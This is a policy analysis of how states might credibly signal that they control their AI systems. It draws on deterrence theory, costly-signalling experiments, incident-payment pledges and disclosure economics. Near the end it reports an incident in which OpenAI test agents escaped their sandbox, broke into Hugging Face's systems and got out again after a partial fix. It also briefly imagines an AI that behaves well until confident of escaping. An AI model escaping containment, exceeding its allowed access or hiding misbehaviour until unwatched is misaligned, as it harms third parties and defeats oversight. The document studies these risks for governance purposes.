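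An AI agent that intrudes into a foreign network would give its owner more room for denial than a missile does. It might pick a target that no human gave it, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. But the rival would have less reason to believe the denial. States carry out cyber-espionage in peacetime without moving troops, so the signs that counted in India's favour would be weak evidence that the state did not order the intrusion.

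### Threats that leave something to chance

A state might also want to seem less in control to make a threat. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatening state creates a risk that war will start even if it does not choose war, and keeps the risk going until the other side gives way. Schelling compared this to two mountain climbers roped together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge, where either might slip.

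Suppose the target would lose 5 units by giving way and each side would lose 100 in a war. The target should give way if resisting carries more than a 5 per cent risk of war. A threatening state that would gain 8 units from the concession might think a 6 per cent risk worth running, although it would never choose war outright. The threat depends on incomplete control, because if the threatening state could end the danger whenever it liked, the target could wait for it to do so.

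Automated nuclear launch could strengthen a threat in two ways. It could commit a leader in advance, since the machine would fire if the rival crossed a line, whether or not firing still made sense. It could also create a risk that the machine would malfunction and fire when nobody had crossed the line. Even a machine that worked as designed would be uncontrollable in the sense used here if it could not be stopped, because the people responsible could not correct it.

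The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once somebody had switched it on, its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If not, it gave a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

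Perimeter is weak evidence that states want to appear out of control. A person still made the final decision, and the aim was to guarantee retaliation after a first strike had killed the leadership. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, and Western analysts described it publicly only in the 1990s, so it could hardly have frightened anyone into a concession before then.

### Do automated threats work?

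Because there is so little history to study, Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version humans control the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and how likely it was to launch one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should join the attack.

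In the first study, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions. The second, with about 1,060 participants, dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. In the third, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
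| Perceived chance of launch if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they became less willing to defy Russia even though they thought a launch, deliberate or mistaken, was about as likely as before. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are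 possible, but each differs somewhat from the mechanism that the theory predicts.

Automating the nuclear threat also mattered less than making it explicit. All the respondents had first read a version in which Putin's warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Among MPs, an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating that threat added a further 0.18. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

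The experiments also leave out the hardest step for a real government, which is proving that the system is switched on. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz say a state would be very unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. The state would also have a reason to bluff, because it could then get the benefits of automation without the danger. It therefore faces much the same problem in proving that it has given up control as in proving that it has kept it.

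It is probably easier for a state to seem dangerous than to seem safe, because a threat doesn't have to be believed as fully as a reassurance. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim of automation could work even if the rival thought it only reasonably possible. A frightened rival may give way over a small chance of catastrophe, and that same chance can be enough to keep it from being reassured.

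Even so, most nuclear powers seem to prefer looking in control. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the published version of the study, notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

### AI systems that are not weapons

A nuclear threat like the one in the experiments lets the target avoid the danger, since NATO can stay out of Estonia. A poorly controlled AI project usually gives a rival no such option. If the owner merely reveals that the system might escape, the rival cannot make it safer by conceding something. The rival can try to sabotage the project, though, and learning of the risk makes sabotage more attractive if it mostly fears an accident.

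A state could bargain by attaching a demand to the risk. For example, a government that had fallen behind in AI might threaten to skip safety tests to catch up unless its rival lifted export controls on chips. Skipping the tests would endanger both states, and the rival could reduce the danger by complying. This is closer to what Schelling had in mind. The threat would still fail if the rival doubted that AI could escape human control, or expected the government to skip the tests even after the controls were lifted.

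AI projects are also easier to attack than nuclear arsenals. A government considering a strike on an automated arsenal has to worry about setting it off, whereas one that corrupts a training run may risk very little. Schwartz and Horowitz think automated nuclear launch carries far greater risks than other military uses of AI, and their published study leaves to later research whether automation makes non-nuclear threats more credible. The experiments therefore offer little support for the idea that a state could coerce others with a badly controlled research system.

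### When these incentives outweigh reassurance

Seeming careless is least risky for a state when its rival is far from attacking. Reassuring the rival then brings little benefit, while deniability could be useful whenever one of the state's AI agents is found somewhere it should not be. A government that regularly uses such agents for espionage might reasonably prefer to be able to claim that they acted without instructions. But if the rival is close to attacking because it fears an accident, the same government would be taking a much larger risk for the same small benefit.

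If a rival mostly fears domination, doubts about whether the state controls its AI systems may calm it. The state can then keep lack of control as an excuse without making an attack more likely.

A government that is losing and needs a concession soon is more tempted to make threats. Schwartz and Horowitz think rivals would be more likely to believe a claim of automated launch from a state in that position, or from an autocratic regime known to distrust its own military. For a threat based on an AI project to work, it would also have to be hard to answer with sabotage, and the state would need some way to reduce the danger once the rival gave in, which it would not have if the laboratory had really lost control of its system.

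Many governments will probably do as India did and try to avoid choosing, by vouching for their systems in general while disowning a single act. An AI developer could similarly blame a careless contractor or a badly configured test. This gets harder with repetition, because after several such incidents a rival would have good reason to conclude either that the safeguards do not work or that the incidents are deliberate.

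## Signals that cost something to send

A government that had lost control of its AI systems would want to claim they were under control just as much as one that had not. An assurance alone is cheap talk, meaning a statement that takes no effort to make and carries no penalty if broken, so a rival learns little from it. To be believed, a state has to do something that would not be worthwhile for a state with poorly controlled systems.

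### Why assurances are not enough

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a foreign AI project is under control. Suppose also that a state with control would always say so, and a state without it would say the same 95 per cent of the time. Hearing the assurance should then raise the rival's estimate to about 51 per cent.

Something similar happened on freelance work platforms, according to MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. The platforms let workers state, free of charge, how many hours a week they had for new work. At first this helped employers, and workers who advertised high availability signed more contracts. Eventually 88.6 per cent of workers claimed to have at least 30 hours free, however busy they were, so employers could learn almost nothing from the claim.

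Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the same point about AI companies. A declaration of ethical commitment shows ethical intent only if companies that make such declarations reliably behave better. She suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and startup investment, observes that signals are credible when they take knowledge and effort to produce, and that generative AI makes them much easier to produce. A long and technically fluent safety report might once have shown that a government employed competent engineers, but now an AI system could write much of it.

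Talk alone still has some effect. Patell and Guest think officials who repeat the same aims over years of diplomacy can lead an adversary to see their intentions a little more favourably. But a government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project would presumably want stronger evidence.

### What separation requires

Separation occurs when a state with well controlled AI finds a signal worth sending and a state with poorly controlled AI does not. A rival who sees the signal can then infer control. If both kinds of state send it, they "pool", and the rival learns nothing. For separation, the signal must cost the well controlled state less than it would gain by being believed, and cost the poorly controlled state more than it would gain. In Kydd's model of reassurance, the corresponding difference is in how willing each kind of state is to take risks.

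A costly signal is therefore not necessarily credible, though people may believe it anyway. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) ran an experiment in which some promises took more effort to send than others. Recipients trusted the high-effort promises more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy.

Withholding a model can sacrifice revenue without showing that its developer can control it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic had judged the model's cybersecurity abilities too dangerous for broad release and gave access only to selected partners, presumably giving up a good deal of revenue. But a company that could not control its model would have had at least as much reason to hold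 it back, so a rival could not infer control from the lost sales.

### Four kinds of cost

Much of the research on costly signals between states builds on a model that James Fearon published in 1997. A state in a crisis wants its opponent to believe that it would fight if challenged. It can tie its hands, by making it more costly to back down later, or sink costs, by spending something now that it can't recover. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these options differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. CSET applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), its brief on signalling.

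A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss later if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include public commitments to test AI models, and a pledge of human control over military AI would also count. To show control, a government might publicly promise to shut down any of its country's AI systems that did unauthorised damage abroad, and to admit investigators from the injured country. The government would lose little by making this promise as long as the systems behaved.

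Sunk costs cannot be recovered, whatever happens next. CSET includes large investments in testing facilities and licensing requirements for AI algorithms in this category. A government could, for example, build a national laboratory to check whether AI systems obey an order to stop. But a state with unruly systems would need such a laboratory at least as much as a state with its systems under control.

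A state also bears installment costs whatever it does, but it bears them in the future. In Quek's example, building a nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. CSET's examples are the continuing verification of AI systems and the tools that account for chip use in data centres. A government might also require developers to reserve a tenth of their computing power for supervising their AI systems. Rivals would have reason to discount that requirement, since a later government could drop it.

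A state incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them by keeping its word. Quek gives the example of bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but would reduce the losses in a war, and so make a threat to fight more believable. Just before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement in the Cuban missile crisis, he received a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties.

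CSET counts investment in more interpretable AI models in this category, because understanding how a model works can save money later. Keeping trained staff and older software ready in hospitals and power grids that rely on AI would be a closer equivalent to the bomb shelter. This would be expensive, but it would make switching off a misbehaving system much less disruptive, so a rival would have more reason to believe that the government would do it.

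Quek tested the four kinds in online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened war over a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does its conduct change the bill? | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
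|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, a small cost made a threat more credible than a free one only when the country could recover it. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Even high installment costs did not make a threat more credible than a free one by a statistically significant margin.

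Politicians seem to respond to costly signals too. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected their judgements of a leader's resolve. All of this concerns threats, but Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei as evidence that the prospect of reputational damage can also make assurances credible. None of these experiments dealt with control of a technology.

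### Why an aggressive state can pay to look restrained

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to test which of the four kinds of cost could make an American promise of restraint believable. In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the adversary then decides whether to attack. If the adversary does not attack, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

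They find that sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Suppose an attack would cost the United States 30 units, and an aggressive United States would gain 50 from dominating its adversary. A restrained state would pay up to 30 to avoid the attack. An aggressive one would pay up to 80, because avoiding the attack also preserves its chance to gain the 50. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the aggressive state would keep paying until it was ready to strike.

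Tying hands works differently. If the United States would lose at least 50 units by breaking its promise, even an aggressive government would have nothing to gain from breaking it. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it, so the adversary could rely on it without learning which kind it faced.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction between commitment, which changes what a state will do, and signalling, which reveals what kind of state it is. In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands can also separate the two kinds of state, but only in the odd case where the aggressive state would rather be attacked early than gain an advantage it could not use.

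It is hard to make the penalty large enough. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A fine or a loss of reputation that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. Pressure from other governments would also count for less, as Delaney warned.

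The type-shift problem is that a sincere government may not stay restrained. Officials change, and so do their aims, perhaps most of all when domination becomes possible. In the formal version, the adversary loses *c* if it attacks and *V* if it is dominated. It attacks if the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive exceeds *c*/*V*. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, the threshold is 20 per cent, so a 25 per cent chance of such a change would lead the adversary to attack even if it fully believed the present government.

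### Putting something valuable in escrow

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options, because a state could lose something concrete, not just its reputation. The United States could place money or other assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. They see three difficulties.

The United States would eventually want its assets back, but if the third party returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. One solution is to use assets that can stay in escrow indefinitely while their owner keeps using them. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and run them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Another option is to return the assets some time after AI reaches an agreed level, which would at least give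 adversaries a period of safety to negotiate or catch up.

It is also unclear how large the deposit would need to be. A sum that Congress might accept could be negligible to a country transformed by AI. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

Finally, an aggressive United States might take its deposit back by force. The custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike the adversary and the custodian at the same time. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

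### When the message is control

The argument against sunk costs is weaker when a state wants to show control instead of restraint. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being left alone, but a state that knows its AI is out of control should gain less than one that has control, because the system may wreck its own networks first. Suppose a controlled project is worth 60 units to its owner and an uncontrolled one is worth 20. A state that gave up 30 units to save its project from attack would show that it believed it had control, since an uncontrolled project would be worth less than it gave up.

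But this would be an extremely wasteful way to prove it. It would also fail if a government that lacked control of its AI still valued its project highly, perhaps because it expected to fix the faults soon or was desperate not to fall behind. Spending the money on safety research instead would not help much either. Patell and Guest note that developers and governments have their own reasons to want models that follow instructions, so such spending is weak evidence of restraint. It is also weak evidence of control, since a state struggling to control its systems might spend even more.

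Tied hands have almost the opposite effect. A large enough penalty can ensure restraint, because the government can choose not to attack, but no penalty can ensure control. It might persuade the government to supervise its AI systems more carefully, yet a system could still escape, however large the penalty. But states that have more accidents would incur larger penalties on average, so accepting a penalty for accidents can distinguish states with better control of their systems from those with worse control.

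The power-shift problem is less serious at first, because a state penalized for an accident next year would still depend on trade and the goodwill of others. But a good record with this year's systems may be a poor guide to whether the state can control far more capable ones.

The type-shift problem is probably worse. A government's intentions may change with an election, but its control over AI can change whenever a developer trains a new model, possibly without any official noticing. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can reassure an adversary that a government's aims have not changed. A state would need new evidence for each new system to give the same reassurance about control.

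### A pledge to pay for each incident

A penalty could separate states that control their AI systems from states that do not, as a simple example shows. The example does not come from the works discussed here, and its numbers are illustrative. A state pledges that, for one year, it will pay an amount *F* to the injured country each time an AI system developed on its territory does unauthorised damage abroad. Being believed is worth 10 units to the state. The chance of an incident during the year is 5 per cent for a state with control and 40 per cent for a state without it. For simplicity, neither can have more than one incident.

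The state with control expects to pay 0.05*F*, so the pledge is worthwhile if *F* is less than 200. The state without control expects to pay 0.40*F*, so the pledge is worthwhile only if *F* is less than 25. If *F* is between 25 and 200, only the state with control makes the pledge.

| Payment per incident (*F*) | Expected cost with control | Expected cost without control | Who pledges? |
|---|---|---|---|
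| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | Both |
| 100 | 5 | 40 | Only the state with control |
| 300 | 15 | 120 | Neither |

Burning money could not show which state deserves to be believed. If being believed is worth 10 to either state, both would burn any amount below 10 and neither would burn more. The pledge is also cheap for the state that deserves to be believed, which expects to pay only 1.5 when *F* is 30.

The pledge resembles a product warranty, which costs a manufacturer less if its products rarely break. Quek traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Michael Spence's "contingent contract", in which a seller accepts terms that depend on the quality the buyer later observes.

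Separation would still be possible if a state without control valued being believed more than a state with control did. If being believed were worth 30 to the state without control, it would stay out whenever *F* was above 75, so any *F* between 75 and 200 would still separate the two. Because its incidents are eight times as likely, separation becomes impossible only if it values being believed at least eight times as much as a state with control does.

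The more serious weakness is that the injured country has to notice the incident. If a state without control could hide nine-tenths of its incidents while an honest state reported all of its own, the state without control would expect to pay for only 4 per cent and the honest state for 5 per cent. The pledge would then be slightly cheaper for the dishonest state, and no value of *F* would deter it without also deterring the honest one.

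The injured country must also be able to show where the AI system came from. A state that had made the pledge would have a new reason to deny that a system was its own, and a rival would have a reason to fake an incident and collect the money. Patell and Guest discuss this risk of deception for automatic penalties, such as a switch that would cut the power to American military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. The larger the penalty, the more certain a state would want to be that an adversary could not trick the system into triggering it.

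Incidents must also be frequent enough to matter before a catastrophe. If the chances were 0.05 and 0.4 per cent, and the pledge's benefit were still only 10, *F* would have to be between 2,500 and 20,000. A government might well refuse to pay that much, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay or collect it. Small incidents must also be a reasonable guide to large ones. An AI system that behaved well until it was confident of escaping would cause no small incidents, so its owner would pay nothing before the escape.

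The state also has to pay when it loses. Chips held abroad could serve as a deposit. Escrow might suit this purpose better than it suits a promise of restraint, because a government embarrassed by an accident has less reason to raid the custodian than one fighting a war of conquest. The contract could also make payment hard to block. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, as Patell and Guest recount, United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A custodian could similarly pay the injured country unless an agreed panel found the claim false within a fixed period.

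If the state had to pay whether or not anyone had ordered the damage, it would also lose most of the financial benefit of calling a deliberate intrusion an accident. A government that wanted to keep that excuse might refuse to make the pledge even if it had excellent control of its AI systems.

### When the sender is sincerely wrong

The example assumes that each state knows how likely an incident is, but a government decides whether to pledge based on what it believes. With *F* at 100 and a benefit of 10, the pledge is worthwhile to any government that puts its chance of an incident below 10 per cent. If the true chance is 40 per cent but the government believes it is 5 per cent, it will make the pledge as readily as a government for which 5 per cent is correct. The rival therefore learns only that the state believes it has control.

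Like Kydd's model, those of Fearon and of Patell and Guest rule out this mistake by assuming that each state knows its own resolve or intentions. Rosenstock allows for it, and points out that if the sender's own observations are noisy, a receiver may be unsure what to conclude even when the sender is honest and both understand the message the same way.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has control, and that if it doesn't, its government is as likely to know this as not. A government will pledge 100 only if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it has control. Seeing the pledge should raise the rival's confidence that the state has control from 50 to 67 per cent. If every government knew whether it had control, the pledge would raise that confidence to 100 per cent. If nine in ten governments without control were unaware that they lacked it, the pledge would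 raise it only to 53 per cent.

A larger payment does not solve this, and could even reward overconfidence. Suppose a government's true chance of an incident is 5 per cent, but its engineers estimate 12 per cent because they know their tests are limited. It would not pledge 100, because it would expect to lose 12 to gain 10. The mistaken government, whose true chance is 40 per cent, would make that pledge. With *F* at 30, however, the cautious government would make the pledge, while a government that knew its chance was 40 per cent would still refuse. A modest payment is enough to exclude states that are bluffing, and raising it further mostly excludes honest states that admit their doubts.

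Recognising that the sender may be mistaken has a diplomatic advantage. Rosenstock warns that if people treat every signal as intentional, questioning a misleading one amounts to accusing the sender of bad faith. A rival that says "we believe you are sincere, but you may be wrong" can ask for more evidence without making that accusation.

### What would narrow the gap

A state could begin by learning more about its own AI systems. The American think tank CNAS (2026) called for requiring developers to tell the government about certain severe risks of misuse or misalignment, especially from models that companies use only internally. It also wants the law to settle in advance who is liable for any resulting incidents. Officials who received these reports would be less likely to unknowingly vouch for a system that was already misbehaving, and a rival that knew about the rules could be more confident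 that the officials' beliefs were accurate.

CNAS also recommends encouraging a market in AI insurance, which could provide a risk estimate from someone other than the developer. An insurer that had to pay for incidents abroad would lose money if it shared the developer's overconfidence, so it would have reason to investigate before setting a price. A rival would learn more from a 5 per cent premium set after a thorough inspection than from the developer's own pledge. But insurers price risks largely from past losses, and they would have few from loss of control of advanced AI.

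Outside testing is a more direct way to check whether AI systems are under control, and its results could also be used in voluntary disclosures. A government that knew its systems were unreliable would hesitate to let a rival's experts test them, but one that mistakenly believed its systems were reliable might agree, and the tests could then reveal the mistake before the systems did any harm. Both sides would have to give up some secrecy, and a system that passed might still behave differently outside the test.

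The rival would also need to know how to interpret a bad result. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that governments rehearse the use of costly signals in exercises with competitors as well as allies. Participants could explore, for instance, whether a rival would treat a failed shutdown test as grounds for sabotage or as a sign of candor. If officials expected sabotage, they would have little reason to look for faults in their own systems, let alone report them.

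Experience can also correct a mistaken belief. In the earlier example, the rival was 67 per cent confident of control after seeing the pledge. If one incident occurred over the following year, the rival's confidence should fall to 20 per cent, because an incident is eight times as likely without control. The government should also become less sure of its own systems. Five years without an incident should instead raise the rival's confidence to about 95 per cent. This assumes that the systems stay the same throughout, and a developer that replaces its main model every few months will never build up such a record for any one model.

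## Publishing safety evidence without being obliged to

When a government pledges to pay for incidents, a rival learns what that government believes about its AI systems. The rival can learn something about the systems themselves from safety evidence, such as test results, incident reports and outside investigations. Disclosure is voluntary when a state releases this evidence without a law or treaty requiring it. In theory, almost every state should do this, because a rival will suspect a state that stays silent.

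### Why silence should look like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their goods even when no one requires it. The same argument applies to states. Suppose each state has a score from 0 to 1 for how well it controls its AI, with every score equally likely. Each state knows its own score, can prove it to a rival without spending or giving up anything, and wants the rival to think its score is high.

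If no state published, the rival would assume the average score of 0.5 for every state. Any state above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Once those states had published, the rival would know that the rest scored below 0.5 and would assume 0.25 for them. States between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by publishing too, which would lower the assumed score for the rest to 0.125, and so on. Economists call this unravelling, and in the end only a state with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

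Governments don't behave like this, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. One weak assumption is that every state wants a high score. A state might want to keep an excuse for accidents, or its rival might mostly fear domination and find good control alarming. But even states that want their AI systems to look well controlled have reasons to stay silent.

### When disclosure has a cost

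Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the unravelling stops partway if disclosure brings a loss. Suppose that a state loses *c* by publishing, measured in the same units as its score, and that states scoring below some threshold *t* stay silent. The rival then assumes that a silent state scores *t*/2, the average between 0 and *t*. A state that publishes a score of *q* gets full credit for it but loses *c*, so it ends up with *q* − *c*.

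A state exactly at the threshold does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. States below 2*c* therefore stay silent.

| Cost of disclosure (*c*) | Who stays silent | Score the rival assumes for a silent state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically nobody | 0 |
| 0.1 | The lowest fifth | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | The lowest three fifths | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Everyone | 0.5 |

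When publishing costs 0.3, a state that scores 0.55 stays silent even though its control is better than average. The rival then assumes it scores 0.3, but publishing would leave it with only 0.25, which is 0.55 minus the cost. When publishing costs 0.5, the rival learns nothing from silence, because even a state with perfect control would gain nothing by publishing.

These results depend on how much the state values being believed. If fear of an attack made each point of the rival's estimate worth twice as much to the state, then at a cost of 0.3 it would stay silent only in the lowest three tenths of cases. A private company may stay silent more often than the state would, because the company gives up the secrets while much of the benefit of a calmer rival goes to the country as a whole. If it counted only half of that benefit, at a cost of 0.1 it would stay silent in two fifths of cases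 instead of one fifth.

### When the rival doubts that there is evidence, or cannot check it

A silent state may have nothing to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility lets those with bad news withhold it. Suppose again that disclosure is free, but there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has never measured its control and so has no score to show. Then states with scores below about 0.41 can stay silent, because the rival cannot tell whether they ran any tests. If that chance falls to 10 per cent, only states with scores below about 0.24 can do this.

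A government could therefore make its silence more informative by letting rivals know that its developers must run certain tests, even without promising to publish the results. But it might then avoid any test it expected to go badly. Developers can also be silent out of ignorance, since no disclosure policy can make them report an incident that nobody has noticed.

Unravelling also fails if the rival cannot verify the evidence. A state that scores 0.2 can then publish a report claiming 0.8, so the rival has little reason to believe the report or to treat silence as a sign of a low score. Most safety evidence is partly verifiable. A rival might be able to confirm that an incident happened on a certain date, but not that the developer has fixed the cause.

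### What safety evidence gives away

The main drawback of publishing safety evidence is that it also reveals other information. An incident in July 2026 provides some examples. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Evidence about control can reveal capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in an intrusion lasting several days to an internal model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, its released model. Foreign intelligence services thus learned that OpenAI had an unreleased system that could drive such an intrusion.

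Publishing safety evidence can also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. The risk is smaller if the developer repairs a flaw before describing it, but spies can still learn something about how a laboratory monitors for intrusions from a report on how it missed one. Details of methods also have commercial value. In the public version of an outside investigation, OpenAI withheld some information about how it had trained the internal model and limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. A private version had more than a hundred. Finally, records and inspections can show saboteurs where the important computers and people are.

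### Transparency against security

Arms control has a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a deal between a state that might build weapons and another that wants to be sure it does not. In the model, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it learned.

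These two requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. Some arrangement can satisfy both sides if the minimum is below the maximum. But when the rival needs more access than the inspected state can safely give, they can't reach a deal, even though one would save them both money. Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, the two sides could always reach a deal, even with imperfect monitoring.

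They use Iraq as an example of the problem. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might expose weaknesses, while France refused to rely on German promises without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each side could count through espionage.

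The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets are kept at the same site. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press reports on them with one where the military runs the sites and the government controls the press. Inspectors would learn less that was new in the first country. On that reasoning, the United States should find it easier than China to open an AI laboratory to inspectors, although this advantage would shrink as American laboratories took on more military work.

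AI still looks like a hard case. A nuclear inspector can check a large reactor without learning how to build a better bomb, but an inspector checking whether an AI system obeys its operators would need access to the system, its training and the people who supervise it, which would expose a laboratory's most valuable secrets. A state that publishes voluntarily is also in a worse position than one in Coe and Vaynman's model, because it gives the information to everyone and gets no promise in return.

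### Revealing the result and hiding the method

Green and Long write that most earlier scholarship saw little incentive for states to reveal secret capabilities. They argue that states have more reason to reveal them during a long peacetime competition, because the political gains are immediate and the military loss matters only if there is a war. They test this argument on American efforts to hunt Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

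The finding that states more readily reveal capabilities they can duplicate and rivals would struggle to counter suggests that a developer with several independent safeguards could risk describing one of them. It should be more reluctant to describe a safeguard it could not replace, or one that attackers could defeat once they understood it. Although a state loses by helping a rival copy its weapons, it may gain if the rival copies its safeguards, because an accident in the rival's laboratory could hurt both states.

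In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) says that a state can reveal some things while concealing others. It could show that it can hit ships from a great distance but keep the missile's technical details secret. This is harder with AI control. Foreign observers can watch a missile hit its target, but when a safeguard works, they see nothing happen. If a state published only that its safeguard caught 99 per cent of misbehaviour in tests, it would protect the method but leave the rival unable to judge whether the tests were any good.

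Holmes also recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked formidable, while American ships carried superior missiles inside their hulls and looked dull. Safety reports could mislead in the same way, because a rival's ministers might trust a long report full of charts more than a short one with the raw records attached.

### What came out after the Hugging Face intrusion

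The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's systems were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked for some exposed credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

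OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was responsible. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem on 29 July, and OpenAI staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August in a late addition to the programme. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, released METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) published a short summary for Redwood the next day under the same title.

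| Publisher | What it had to work with | What its account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Records from its own systems | Events inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its own records and staff, with checks by outside advisers | The exact prompt, code and most of the agents' messages |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 agent transcripts, a record of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Whether the safeguards were adequate and whether the repairs will work |

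OpenAI's report contains several unflattering facts. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over a server in its research network. It shut the server down, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day. OpenAI concedes in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly described a failure to act on several warnings.

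Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, any code, and the more alarming messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's post-mortem was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for some of these omissions, but a foreign reader cannot tell those apart from omissions that spare the company embarrassment.

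### What the outside investigators could see

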